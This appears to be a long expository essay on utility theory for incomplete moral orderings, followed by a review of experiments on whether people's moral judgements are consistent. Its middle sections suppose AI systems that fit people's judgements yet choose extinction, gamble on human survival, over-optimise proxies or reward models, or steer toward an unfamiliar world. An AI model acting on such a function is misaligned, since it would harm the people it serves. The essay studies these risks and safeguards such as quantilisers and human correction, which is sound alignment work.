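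Peleg's theorem gives conditions under which a compatible function can also be continuous. The strict ordering must be transitive, and some countable set of outcomes must include one strictly between any two strictly ranked outcomes. An outcome worse than x must stay worse than x after a small enough change. If x ≻ y, x must also be better than every limit of outcomes worse than y. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The six-world example fails the countable-set condition because nothing lies between D and E, yet it has many compatible functions.

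Fairness between generations produces another counterexample. Suppose a world is an infinite sequence of welfare levels between 0 and 1, one for each generation. Many people would accept that a world is better if some generations are better off and none is worse off. Many would also accept that exchanging the positions of two generations leaves a world equally good. Total welfare satisfies both principles if there are finitely many generations, but Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no function satisfies both if there are infinitely many.

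Gorno and Monteiro show that a function satisfying both principles would be a Richter–Peleg function for the ordering that the principles generate. The ordering is consistent and has complete extensions, but no such function exists for it. Allowing equally good worlds to have different numbers wouldn't help, because we could turn any compatible function into a Richter–Peleg function by picking one world from each group of equally good worlds and giving its number to the whole group.

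One response to these failures is to give each outcome more than one number. The two lexicographic values could form a pair, where the second number matters only if the first numbers tie. Herzberg (2009), in *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*, proves a theorem of this kind for preferences over lotteries, including incomplete preferences, where the slightest chance of one outcome outweighs anything at a lower level. The examples include Pascal's wager, in which any chance of salvation outweighs all worldly goods, and military decisions in which commanders should risk nearly everything to win a war. An AI that used such pairs would need a broader definition of compatibility, because its utilities would not be single numbers.

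People can make only finitely many judgements one at a time, so when researchers collect intuitions case by case, only a cycle can rule out a compatible utility function. A general principle covers infinitely many pairs of outcomes at once, so someone who accepts such a principle may have an ordering that no utility function fits, even if they have never contradicted themselves.

### What a single function leaves out

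A utility function that represents a complete ordering determines that ordering, but a function compatible with a partial ordering does not determine the partial ordering. If F and C both have the number 3, the person may consider them equally good or may be unable to compare them. If F has 3 and N has 0, the person may prefer F or may have no view. A function compatible with one set of judgements is also compatible with any subset of them, so an engineer who had only the numbers could not tell which of the 15 comparisons came from human intuitions and which came from constructing the function.

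A compatible function is still useful for making choices. An option with the highest number is always undominated, because a better available option would have a higher number. But an undominated option may not have the highest number. Gorno and Monteiro prove that if a transitive ordering has a Richter–Peleg function, then for any set of available options it has one that gives the highest number to all the undominated options and no others. They also prove that different sets may need different functions.

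For example, if only F and N of the six worlds are available, both are undominated, so they would need equal numbers. If only N and E are available, they would need equal numbers for the same reason. F and E would then have equal numbers too, even though F is better than E.

### Sets of utility functions

A set of utility functions can preserve what a single one loses. In a multi-utility representation, x is at least as good as y if and only if every function in the set gives x at least as high a number as y. If one function gives x the higher number and another gives y the higher number, x and y are incomparable. Two functions are enough for the six worlds:

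| Utility function | F | C | S | D | E | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| u₂ | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Both functions rank F and C above S, S above D, and D above E. F is higher than C on u₁ but lower on u₂, so the two are incomparable. N is at the top of u₁ and the bottom of u₂, so it is incomparable with every other outcome. Together, the two functions reproduce the nine comparisons and six incomparable pairs of the original ordering.

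Such a set always exists. One example has, for each outcome z, a function that gives 1 to every outcome at least as good as z and 0 to all others. If x is at least as good as y, transitivity ensures that x gets 1 from every function that gives 1 to y. If x is not at least as good as y, the function for y gives 1 to y and 0 to x. This proof works for any number of outcomes, so it also covers the lexicographic ranking. Evren and Ok (2011) developed the general theory in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*.

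However, the functions in this proof may not be compatible with the ordering. In the six-world example, the function for N is the incompatible one that gives 1 to the strange world, N, and 0 to everything else. It does no harm in the set, because other functions put F above S. But an AI that used it alone would be indifferent between flourishing and extinction.

It would be safer if every function in the set were compatible. In *Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations of preorders*, Alcantud, Bosi and Zuanon (2015) prove that a set of Richter–Peleg functions can represent an ordering exactly when the ordering has at least one such function. Given a Richter–Peleg function f and any multi-utility representation, they add ever smaller positive multiples of f to each member. Adding f breaks ties between strictly ranked outcomes, and including ever smaller multiples ensures that incomparable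 outcomes stay incomparable. Every ordering of a countable set of outcomes has a representation of this kind, but the lexicographic ranking of freedom and wealth does not.

The set of compatible utility functions needed to represent an ordering may have to be infinite. If freedom and cohesion vary continuously and a world is better only when it has more of one and no less of the other, the two functions "freedom" and "cohesion" represent the ordering. Neither is compatible, since "freedom" gives two equally free worlds the same value even if one is more cohesive, and "cohesion" has the corresponding flaw. Weighted averages of freedom and cohesion are compatible as long as both weights are positive, but finitely many of them can't represent the ordering. With freedom weights of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, all nine averages are higher for a world with 0.5 more freedom and 0.05 less cohesion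 than another, although the person has no view about which world is better. Alcantud and colleagues prove more generally that on a connected space of outcomes (roughly, one without gaps), finitely many continuous Richter–Peleg functions can't represent an incomplete ordering that contains at least one strict comparison.

### Lotteries without completeness

An AI that faces risk needs a utility function whose expected values fit people's judgements about lotteries, but such a function may not exist even if those judgements contain no cycles. The two choices in Allais's example form no cycle, since they involve four different options, yet no utility function has expected values that fit both.

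One lottery uses a fair coin to pick between the two options that many people choose, the certain $2,400 and the 33 per cent chance of $2,500. A second lottery uses a fair coin to pick between the two options they reject. Both lotteries give a 50 per cent chance of $2,400, a 16.5 per cent chance of $2,500 and a 33.5 per cent chance of nothing. Independence would make the first lottery better than the second, but the two are identical, so these choices conflict with independence.

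With finitely many outcomes, a finite list of strict judgements about lotteries has a compatible expected utility function exactly when no weighted mixture of the preferred lotteries equals the mixture of the rejected lotteries with the same weights. This follows from Gordan's theorem on linear inequalities. Ordinary cycles are a special case, because x ≻ y, y ≻ z and z ≻ x have the same three lotteries on the preferred and rejected sides, so equal weights give the same mixture.

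Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, gave the first systematic theory of expected utility for incomplete preferences. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, quote his view that completeness is "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". Aumann kept transitivity and independence, but had to add the assumption that every lottery is at least as good as itself, which completeness would have implied. His independence axiom works in both directions, so adding a shared third lottery to both sides of a comparison, or removing it, preserves the comparison. His continuity axiom is weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's. It requires that if every mixture of x and y that includes some chance of x is better than z, then z is not better than y.

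For lotteries over finitely many outcomes, these axioms guarantee a utility function whose expected value is higher for x than for y whenever x ≻ y. As in the case without risk, x may have a higher expected value than y even when x ≻ y does not hold.

An undominated lottery may not maximise the expected value of any compatible utility function, even when the set of options is built by mixing a finite number of lotteries. Aumann had also stated that it always does for such sets. His correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1964) showed that the result holds under a stronger continuity assumption, or if a finite number of linear functions define the ordering.

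Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, replaced the single utility function with a set of functions. In their theorem, one lottery is at least as good as another if and only if its expected utility is at least as high for every function in the set. The ordering must be transitive and satisfy independence. It must also hold in the limit, so if each lottery in one convergent sequence is at least as good as the corresponding lottery in another, the first sequence's limit must be at least as good as the second's. With finitely many outcomes, this last requirement can be replaced by a simpler one: if every mixture of x and y that includes some chance of x is better than z, then y must be at least as good as z. McCarthy and colleagues show that with infinitely many outcomes, this simpler condition can hold even when no suitable set of functions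 exists.

Suppose one person is torn between the utility functions of the two people who disagreed about risking today's world. Both functions give E the number 0 and F the number 1, but one puts S at 0.75 and the other at 0.999. Under either function, a gamble between F and E has an expected utility equal to the chance of F. The person ranks the gamble below S if that chance is 75 per cent or less, and above S if it is 99.9 per cent or more. In between, the gamble and S are incomparable. Adding a third function that puts S at 0.9 would not change these rankings, because that function is a weighted average of the other two.

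That third function, used alone, is the kind of compatible function that Aumann's theorem provides. It is consistent with every comparison the person makes. But an AI using it would choose a 95 per cent chance of F over today's world, accepting a 5 per cent risk of extinction that the person never judged worth taking.

The strange world, N, is harder to represent. If one function gives N the number 2 and another gives it −1, N is incomparable with every lottery over the other five worlds. But a lottery with a one in a thousand chance of N and F otherwise would be better than extinction on both functions, so the person would have to agree that such a small chance of N can't outweigh the benefits of F. Someone with no view about N would need functions that give it every number. The person could then compare two lotteries only if both had exactly the same chance of N. Most real actions probably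 differ at least slightly in their chance of leading to a world that nobody has intuitions about, so this person could rank hardly any of them.

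## What would an AI with a compatible utility function do?

If every option leads to a known outcome, an AI with a compatible utility function never chooses an option that people judge worse than another available one. Compatibility guarantees nothing more, because each of the remaining options is the top choice of some compatible function. When outcomes are risky, the guarantee is much weaker, and a compatible AI can accept nearly any gamble with human survival.

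### Choices between known outcomes

An available option is undominated if people judge no other available option to be better. An AI that maximises a compatible utility function always picks an undominated option, because any option people judged better would have a higher utility.

With finitely many outcomes, the converse is also true. For any undominated option x, we can construct a compatible function that gives x the highest number of all the available options:

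1. Start with any compatible function, such as the one that counts how many outcomes lie below each outcome.
2. Add the same large bonus to x and to every outcome that people judge better than x. The bonus must be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest numbers in step 1.

The new function is still compatible. Suppose y ≻ z and z gets the bonus. Then z is either x or better than x, so by transitivity y is better than x and gets the bonus too. The bonus therefore never lifts z above y. It also puts x ahead of every other available option, because the only other outcomes that get the bonus are better than x, and none of them is available.

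In the six-world example, suppose an AI must choose between F (flourishing with much freedom) and N (the strange world). Counting gives F a score of 3 and N a score of 0. The person judges no world better than N, so only N gets the bonus, and a bonus of 10 puts it ahead by 10 to 3. An AI with this function would choose N without contradicting any of the person's judgements. Of the 12 strict rankings that fit those judgements, three put N above F.

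What a compatible AI might do depends on which worlds it can bring about:

| Available worlds | Possible choices |
|---|---|
| All six | F, C or N |
| F and N | F or N |
| S, D and E | S |
| D, E and N | D or N |
| E and N | E or N |

The condition rules out extinction (E) only when the AI could bring about F, C, S or D instead. If the only alternative is N, the condition allows the AI to choose extinction.

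Using the same compatible function for every choice adds some protection, because an AI that does so can't be led from flourishing (F) to extinction (E) through the strange world (N). Choosing N over F and then E over N would mean picking an undominated option each time. But the two choices together require U(E) ≥ U(N) ≥ U(F), and a compatible function must have U(F) > U(E) because people judge F better than E.

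### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes and assumes that people want more of each. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. A robot maximises an objective that depends on only some of the attributes. If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its lowest possible level, since otherwise the robot could reduce it further and spend the freed resources on something in its objective.

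One of their examples is a content recommendation system. Its designers give equal weight to advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. If none of them can fall below zero, the best total is 20, with 5 for each. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 for each and nothing for diversity or well-being, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, the total rises at first and then falls below its starting level. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports very similar curves from experiments with reward models, which learn to predict human preferences and are then used as targets for training other models.

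Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the harm can be unlimited if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and if any sufficiently extreme change to the world is either impossible or very bad. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that the second assumption rules out any limit to how bad things can get. The theorem doesn't show that the robot makes things worse than they are now. Suppose people value happiness and beauty equally, and 2 to the power of happiness plus 2 to the power of beauty can't exceed 20. A robot that maximises happiness alone ends with about 4.25 of it and no beauty. People are then worse off if they started with 3 of each, but better off if they started with 2 of each.

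Neth proposes a different condition for harm, which is that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every feasible world in which it is at its minimum is worse than today's world. This condition uses only the order of outcomes, which need not be complete, so it also makes sense for a partial ordering of moral intuitions.

A compatible function can't omit anything that affects people's judgements. If two worlds differ only in cohesion and people judge the more cohesive one better, the function must give that world a higher number, but the difference can be tiny. Suppose freedom and cohesion compete for the same fixed resources, one unit of resources produces one unit of either, and an AI maximises freedom plus 0.001 times cohesion. This function is compatible with the judgement that more of either is better, yet the AI would put all the resources into freedom, just as it would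 if the function omitted cohesion.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result of this kind. The AI it considers values every attribute that people value and may differ only in how it trades them off. A feasible world is efficient if no other feasible world has more of one attribute and at least as much of the rest. If the attributes have limits, then for any efficient world, including the one people like least, some such AI would steer towards it. In one example, an AI that runs a restaurant values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The theorem extends the result about undominated options to infinitely many outcomes and continuous utility functions.

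The world a compatible AI ranks highest can even be the worst one by human standards. Cross and colleagues show that this is possible exactly when some feasible world is unranked against every other. They call such worlds possible but not very natural when attributes define the ordering. They are much easier to find when moral intuitions define it, because any world as unfamiliar as N is one. People might come to understand N and find it worse than extinction, but a compatible AI could already have chosen it by then.

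Functions that are almost compatible, like those in Dearnaley's boundary region, can be worse. Cross and colleagues give the example of an AI that controls two railway switches. It values three of the four settings exactly as people do, but gives the highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains crash. If people strictly rank 1,000 outcomes and an AI's ranking differs only in putting the worst one first, the AI agrees with 99.8 per cent of human pairwise comparisons but would choose the worst outcome. The share of comparisons that an AI gets right is therefore a poor measure of how well its utility function fits human intuitions.

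These results prove that harmful functions exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues note that estimating the likelihood would require a probability distribution over the functions an AI might learn. Its shape matters a good deal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the true goal plus a random error. Maximising the measure causes only a very weak form of Goodhart's law if the errors follow a normal distribution, but the effect can be severe if extreme errors are more common.

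### Choices under risk

Leaving out C and N for now, one utility function compatible with the person's judgements is U(E) = 0, U(D) = 0.5, U(S) = 1 and U(F) = 1,000,000. A gamble with probability p of flourishing, and extinction otherwise, has an expected utility of 1,000,000 × p, while today's world has a utility of 1. The AI therefore takes the gamble whenever p is more than one in a million. If p is two in a million, it accepts a 99.9998 per cent chance of extinction.

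The same is possible for any chance above zero if U(F) is large enough. At the other extreme, an AI with U(F) = 1.000001 would refuse a 99.999 per cent chance of flourishing. Philosophers disagree about whether a coherent system of values must accept tiny chances of enormous benefits. Cross and colleagues cite Wilkinson, who argued in 2022 that it must, and a 2025 rebuttal by Bottomley and Williamson. But that dispute is about benefits that really are enormous, whereas here nobody has judged flourishing to be a million times as good as anything. The ordering merely allows that number.

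Stochastic dominance is the only protection left. A set of outcomes is an upper set if it includes every outcome that people judge better than at least one of its members. For F ≻ S ≻ D ≻ E, the upper sets are {F}, {F, S} and {F, S, D}, apart from the empty set and the whole set. One lottery stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as much probability to every upper set and more to at least one. For example, an even chance of F or S dominates an even chance of S or D. *Stochastic monotonicity and realizable monotonicity* credits the mathematician Volker Strassen with an equivalent description, which amounts to saying that we can turn the dominated lottery into the dominant one by moving probability only from worse outcomes to better ones.

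Every compatible AI prefers the dominating lottery, because moving probability to a better outcome raises expected utility on any compatible function. No other comparison between different lotteries is guaranteed. If lottery q gives some upper set more probability than lottery p does, we can take a compatible function and add a bonus to every outcome in that set. The function stays compatible, and a large enough bonus gives q the higher expected utility. *Unambiguous Efficiency of Random Allocations* (2024) makes the same point about a planner who knows only how someone orders the outcomes. The planner can be sure which of two lotteries that person prefers exactly when one stochastically dominates the other.

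The gamble on flourishing gives more probability to {F} than today's world does, while today's world gives more to {F, S}. Neither dominates the other unless the chance of flourishing is 0 or 1. Stochastic dominance therefore stops an AI from swapping today's world for certain extinction, but it allows a swap for near-certain extinction with a small chance of flourishing.

With a partial ordering, checking the chance of getting something at least as good as each outcome isn't enough to compare two lotteries. A world T with as much freedom as F and as much cohesion as C is better than both. An even chance of T or S gives a 50 per cent chance of something at least as good as F, and so does an even chance of F or C. The same is true for C, and the T–S lottery does at least as well on every test of this kind. But the F–C lottery is certain to produce a flourishing world, while the T–S lottery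 has only a 50 per cent chance of producing one. An AI that valued all the flourishing worlds almost equally, and far above today's, would choose F–C. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) uses the simple test as an informal explanation, but its formal definition matches up the outcomes of the two lotteries.

Stochastic dominance does settle some choices between options whose results are incomparable in every possible case. Suppose a hidden coin toss has decided which of two buttons leads to F and which to C. Someone then slightly improves whatever the left button produces. The two results may still be incomparable whichever way the coin fell. But the left button now offers an even chance of a better F or a better C, so it dominates the right one. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) discusses this case, from the philosopher Caspar Hare, as an advantage of stochastic dominance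 over expected-value reasoning.

The strange world removes most of this protection, because neither of two lotteries dominates the other unless both have the same chance of N. Suppose an AI must choose between F for certain and a gamble that gives a one-in-a-million chance of N and otherwise extinction. If U(F) = 3, U(E) = 0 and U(N) = 10 billion, the gamble has an expected utility of 10,000, compared with 3 for F, so the AI takes it. People are sure that flourishing is better than extinction, but that judgement can't rule out a gamble that has any chance of N, however small.

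Under risk, too, every undominated lottery is the choice of some compatible AI, if the AI can choose any mixture of a finite list of lotteries. Carroll (2010) proves this for any convex and open set of utility functions in *An Efficiency Theorem for Incompletely Known Preferences*. Compatible functions form such a set, since the average of two of them is compatible and a small enough change to a function's values never reverses a strict inequality. Aumann's exceptions for orderings of lotteries don't arise here, because a finite number of linear inequalities defines the dominance relation.

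If the AI can't randomise, compatibility rules out slightly more. Suppose it has three options:

| Option | F | S | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Today's world | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Compromise | 25% | 50% | 25% |

No compatible AI would choose the compromise, although neither of the other two options dominates it. If U(F) = 1 and U(E) = 0, the compromise is at least as good as the gamble only if U(S) is at least 0.7, and at least as good as today's world only if U(S) is at most 0.5. Tossing a coin between the other two options would give a 30 per cent chance of F, 50 per cent of S and 20 per cent of E, which dominates the compromise. Cheng and Börgers (2023), in *Dominance and Optimality*, prove that "undominated" means the same as "best on some admissible function" only if such mixtures count as options. When they do, someone who knows only that an AI is compatible can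 predict only that it will avoid dominated options.

### Judging lotteries as well as outcomes

Asking people about lotteries is one way to rule out reckless gambles. Suppose extinction has utility U(E) = 0, flourishing has utility U(F) = 1, and people judge today's world, S, better than a 75 per cent chance of flourishing with extinction otherwise. U(S) must then be above 0.75. The AI that gambled on a two-in-a-million chance has a U(S) of 0.000001 on this scale, so it is no longer compatible.

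Each judgement adds a strict inequality, so the set of compatible utility functions stays convex and open, and Carroll's theorem still applies. The AI remains free to choose wherever people have made no judgement.

This repair depends on people judging lotteries consistently, which many don't do in Allais's example. Dearnaley's ordering is also supposed to come from evolved intuitions, and evolution probably did not give anyone reliable intuitions about one-in-a-million chances.

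It also doesn't help with N unless people are willing to make some judgement that involves N. They might agree that F for certain is better than a 1-in-1,000 chance of N with extinction otherwise, which would keep U(N) below 1,000. Even then, an AI with U(N) = 999 would give up F for a 1-in-500 chance of N.

### Giving survival absolute priority

Dearnaley's priority for survival would also prevent the gamble on flourishing. Suppose an AI that always minimises the risk of extinction first has two plans:

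| Plan | Chance of extinction | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | Flourishing |
| B | 1% minus one in a quadrillion | Lasting subjugation |

The AI chooses plan B, permanently subjugating everyone to reduce the risk of extinction by one part in a quadrillion. No improvement to the world in plan A would change this choice. Stochastic dominance doesn't prevent it, because the upper set {F, C, S, D} is slightly more probable under plan B.

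A fixed limit on extinction risk avoids this result. The AI could rule out any option with an extinction risk above one in a million and choose the best of the rest. But if it made a million independent decisions, each with a risk of one in a million, the total chance of extinction would be about 63 per cent. The limit would therefore have to apply to all its decisions together, and the AI would still need another rule for cases where every option exceeds it.

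A large but finite penalty for extinction gives more sensible results. With U(F) = 1, U(S) = 0, U(D) = −1 and U(E) = −1,000,000, the AI gives up today's world for a chance of flourishing only if the risk of extinction is below about one in a million. When the overall risk is small, it accepts subjugation instead of flourishing only if this lowers the risk by more than about two in a million. These exchange rates may be reasonable, but the ordering of outcomes doesn't contain them, so they have to come from judgements about lotteries or from the AI's builders.

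### Guarding against unjudged worlds

The simplest way to keep an AI away from N is to give N a low utility. But if N ranks below extinction, the AI would rather kill everyone than let an unfamiliar world come about. If N ranks between extinction and lasting subjugation, the AI would choose subjugation over any unfamiliar world. Ranking N anywhere requires a judgement that people haven't made. The boundaries of N are also unclear, because most distant futures probably contain something about which nobody now has intuitions. Someone living in 1500 could hardly have judged much of the present world, and an AI that avoided everything unfamiliar might try to stop the world from changing.

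Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a robot that leaves unchanged every attribute that its objective omits. If the robot values the other attributes as people do when the omitted ones stay fixed, any gain on its objective is also a gain for people. They concede that it would be hard to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

They also consider letting people replace the objective as the robot works. If the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react, those people can guarantee improvement for a while by choosing an objective that includes the attributes that matter most at that moment. If the robot also holds the omitted attributes fixed, and each new objective pairs the attributes that matter most with those that matter least, the process converges on the best feasible world.

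Neth objects that people would have to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters, and if they could do that, they would hardly need a simplified objective. A more modest strategy is to stop the AI whenever things seem to be getting worse and then look for a better objective. This requires only a rough sense of whether things are getting better or worse, but people don't have even that for N.

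Limiting how hard the AI optimises doesn't require a judgement about N. Cross and colleagues suggest designs such as quantilisers, which select from the top fraction of options instead of always taking the best. Suppose one plan in a thousand leads to N and the AI rates those plans highest. A maximiser always chooses one of them. A quantiliser that picks at random from the top tenth does so 1 per cent of the time. The method works only if plans that lead to N are rare, and even a 1 per cent chance per decision adds up to a large one over many decisions. A quantiliser may also choose a plan that people judge worse than an available alternative, which a maximiser with a compatible utility function never does when outcomes are certain.

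## How consistent are people's moral judgements in experiments?

People's moral judgements are fairly consistent within a single narrow task, such as dividing money with a stranger or deciding whose lives to save in a war. They are less consistent when researchers change which other cases people see, and people often answer a hard question differently when asked again on another day. Many would rather toss a coin than rank two patients who both need a kidney. These experiments use small sets of similar options, so they provide only indirect evidence about an ordering of all outcomes.

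### A test for contradictory choices

Economists usually test consistency by looking at choices. Suppose you divide 40 tokens between yourself and a stranger on two occasions. On the first, each token is worth 3 points if you keep it and 1 point if you give it away. On the second, these values are the other way round. Here is one possible pair of choices:

| Occasion | Tokens kept | Tokens given | Your points | Stranger's points |
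|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 35 | 15 | 35 |
| Second | 35 | 5 | 35 | 15 |

If more points for both people are always better, these choices contradict each other. On the first occasion, you could have kept 12 tokens and given 28, which would have earned you 36 points and the other person 28. That is better for both of you than 35 and 15. You chose 15 and 35, which implies that you rank it above 35 and 15. On the second occasion, you could have had 28 and 36, which is better for both of you than 15 and 35. You chose 35 and 15, which implies the opposite ranking.

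The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including longer ones. A person who chooses one result when another is available reveals that they consider the first at least as good as the second. These comparisons can form a chain, and if a chain leads from A down to B, GARP requires that the person never chose B when they could have had A with tokens to spare.

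If someone's choices satisfy GARP, some utility function fits them. For example, suppose you keep 20 tokens and give 20 on both occasions, so the results are 60 and 20, then 20 and 60. If s is your points and o is the stranger's, this function fits both choices:

U(s, o) = the smaller of s/3 + o and s + o/3.

The first expression is the number of tokens a result costs on the first occasion, and the second is the number it costs on the second occasion. Everything available on the first occasion costs at most 40 tokens then, so its utility is at most 40. The result you chose costs 40 tokens on the first occasion and about 67 on the second, so its utility is exactly 40, and nothing else available is better. The same reasoning applies to the second occasion.

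With more choices, we may have to rescale each cost and add a constant to it before taking the smallest. The economist Sydney Afriat showed in the 1960s that suitable scaling factors and constants exist exactly when the choices contain no contradiction of this kind. Many other functions fit the same choices.

### Giving money away

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, gave this kind of test to 176 economics students. Most students divided tokens in eight situations, including the two above, and the last group of 34 had eleven. Each point was worth 10 cents. The researchers picked one decision at random for each student and paid out the money, so being generous cost students real money.

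Only 18 students violated the axioms. For 14 of them, a tiny change in their choices would have removed every violation, and the researchers considered only three students' violations serious. Students were unlikely to pass the test by chance, since simulated students who chose at random violated the axioms 78 per cent of the time with eight decisions and 95 per cent of the time with eleven.

The students had very different utility functions. Forty kept everything, 25 always gave both people the same number of points, and 11 gave the tokens to whoever would get more points from them. The rest fell in between. A student who keeps everything passes the test without making any moral judgement, so the result shows that generosity can be consistent, but not that all these choices expressed moral views.

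The test also assumes that more points for both people are better. In an extra task, the last group could reduce the value of every point, which lowered both people's payments. Eight of the 34 students did this at least once, mostly when the stranger would otherwise have received much more than the student. Four of the eight failed even a modified test that allowed for such preferences.

### Trading civilians' lives against soldiers'

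Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, applied GARP to moral intuitions. They asked 1,745 American adults to imagine a war that country A is certain to win against country B. In one scenario, 6 million soldiers will die if A fights only with conventional weapons. If A bombs B's cities and kills 4 million civilians, B will surrender at once and almost no soldiers will die. A can also choose to kill fewer civilians, saving about six soldiers for every four civilians it kills. Participants chose the option they felt was morally right.

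Each person answered 21 scenarios with different numbers under each of two background stories. In the basic story, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other story, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

| Story | People with no GARP violations | Average weight on civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Neither group willing | 71% | 0.61 |
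| Civilians supported the war | 77% | 0.49 |
| Soldiers volunteered | 78% | 0.80 |

The weights come from a utility function that the researchers fitted to the average answers. A weight of 0.5 means caring equally about civilians and soldiers. Random answers produced a median of 61 violations out of a possible 152. The researchers also simulated people who responded to the numbers as participants did on average, but whose answers to different scenarios were unrelated. They had a median of 45 violations, and almost none had zero.

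The 367 people who gave the same extreme answer throughout, such as sparing every civilian, could hardly contradict themselves. The people who compromised are a better test of consistency. In each story, between 58 and 64 per cent of them had no violations, and about 90 per cent had seven or fewer.

Guzmán and colleagues infer that people have an evolved mental system that gives each option a degree of rightness and selects the highest. Those degrees of rightness form a utility function, so this work is some of the best evidence that moral intuitions can fit one. The psychologist Joshua Greene has a rival theory, in which emotional prohibitions conflict with deliberate reasoning in moral dilemmas. Greene replied that his theory allows for compromises. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered in *Reply to Greene* that it can't explain compromises that also satisfy the axioms of rational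 choice. The dispute is about what causes the judgements, and the finding that they are consistent doesn't depend on who is right.

However, Guzmán and colleagues also think the mind builds each of these utility functions for a particular situation and then discards it. In the experiment, 78 per cent of people changed some of their answers when the background story changed. This isn't a contradiction, because the death of a conscript and the death of a volunteer are different outcomes if we describe them fully. The changes also mostly made moral sense, as 69 per cent of participants never sacrificed more members of a group when it was unwilling than when it was willing. One ordering could therefore include both stories. But if people build a new function each time, nothing may ensure that the functions for different situations are consistent with each other.

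### From one task to many

A person can be perfectly consistent in several tasks and still have a cycle when we combine them. Suppose someone compares worlds that differ in freedom, cohesion and wealth, in three separate tasks:

1. When trading freedom against cohesion, they treat one unit of each as equally valuable.
2. When trading cohesion against wealth, they treat one unit of wealth as worth two of cohesion.
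3. When trading wealth against freedom, they treat one unit of freedom as worth two of wealth.

The person's choices in each task fit a simple utility function, so the person would pass GARP in all three. According to the first task, we improve any world by giving up two units of freedom for four of cohesion. According to the second, we improve it again by exchanging those four units of cohesion for three of wealth, and according to the third, we improve it once more by exchanging the three units of wealth for two of freedom. These three improvements return us to the original world, so no utility function is compatible with all three judgements.

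The token experiment and the war experiment each involved one trade-off between two things, so they couldn't detect a cycle like this. Consistency may also be harder when people compare many things at once. Andreoni and Miller mention a 1997 study by Reinhard Sippel in which people chose among eight goods, from Coca-Cola to video games, and 95 per cent violated GARP. A later study by Aurelio Mattei, also with eight goods, found that 30 to 50 per cent of people violated it. These were choices about consumption, and more complicated tests give people more chances to make mistakes, but complete outcomes differ in far more than eight respects.

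### Trolley cases side by side

Most people think it is permissible to divert the runaway trolley towards one person, but wrong to push the large man off the bridge. These judgements are consistent if how someone dies matters as well as how many die. A more serious problem for a fixed ordering is that people's answer to one case can depend on whether they are also considering the other.

Kelman and Kreps (2014), in *Playing with Trolleys*, found that the answers to the two cases often move closer together when people see both, mainly because they become less willing to divert the trolley. Kelman and Kreps conclude that people hold the intuition in favour of diverting more weakly than the intuition against pushing, and revise it more easily. Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2016), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, also report that considering the two dilemmas together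 makes people's answers more consistent.

This sort of consistency between cases can make a person's answer to one case depend on whether they have seen the other. Someone who approves of diverting the trolley when they see that case alone, but would disapprove after seeing both cases, has no stable judgement about diverting. An AI that learned from isolated cases would learn a different ordering from one that learned from pairs, and the greater consistency of the second ordering doesn't by itself show that it is more accurate.

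People's judgements can also depend on which other options are available. Wiegmann and Meyer, in *When killing the heavy man seems right*, report that adding options to the bridge case can make people more willing to kill the man. If people picked the best outcome from a fixed ranking, they might choose one of the added options, but those options couldn't change how killing the man compares with doing nothing.

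Expertise in philosophy doesn't seem to make moral judgements more consistent. In 2012, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman reported that the order in which moral dilemmas were presented influenced professional philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. In a 2015 study, they found similar effects even among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or had held a stable opinion about it beforehand. Encouraging participants to pause and reflect didn't reduce the effects.

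### Noise and real cycles

People can give cyclical answers without having cyclical preferences. Suppose a person ranks x above y and y above z, but gives the wrong answer to one question in ten. If the mistakes are independent, their answers about the three pairs will form a cycle 9 per cent of the time. Six fully ranked outcomes contain 20 such triples, so this person's answers would contain 1.8 three-step cycles on average. Someone who finds x, y and z equally good and answers at random would produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time.

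The number of cycles is also a poor guide to how inconsistent someone is. *Transitivity of Preferences*, by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, gives the example of a person who compares the numbers from 0 to 101 and prefers the larger number in every pair except one. If the person prefers 0 to 2, there is one three-step cycle. If they prefer 0 to 101, there are 100 three-step cycles. In both cases, changing one answer would restore a perfect ordering.

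The most famous evidence for real cycles comes from *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) by the psychologist Amos Tversky, who used five gambles ranging from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Each step raised the chance of winning by 1/24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents. The chances of neighbouring gambles were hard to tell apart, so people might choose the larger prize. But the difference in chances between the first and last gambles was obvious, so there people might choose the better chance, which would complete a cycle.

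Eight students from a group of 18 volunteers compared every pair of gambles 20 times. Students didn't always make the same choice when they saw a pair again, so Tversky counted each student as preferring the gamble they chose more often. Several students' preferences, counted this way, formed cycles.

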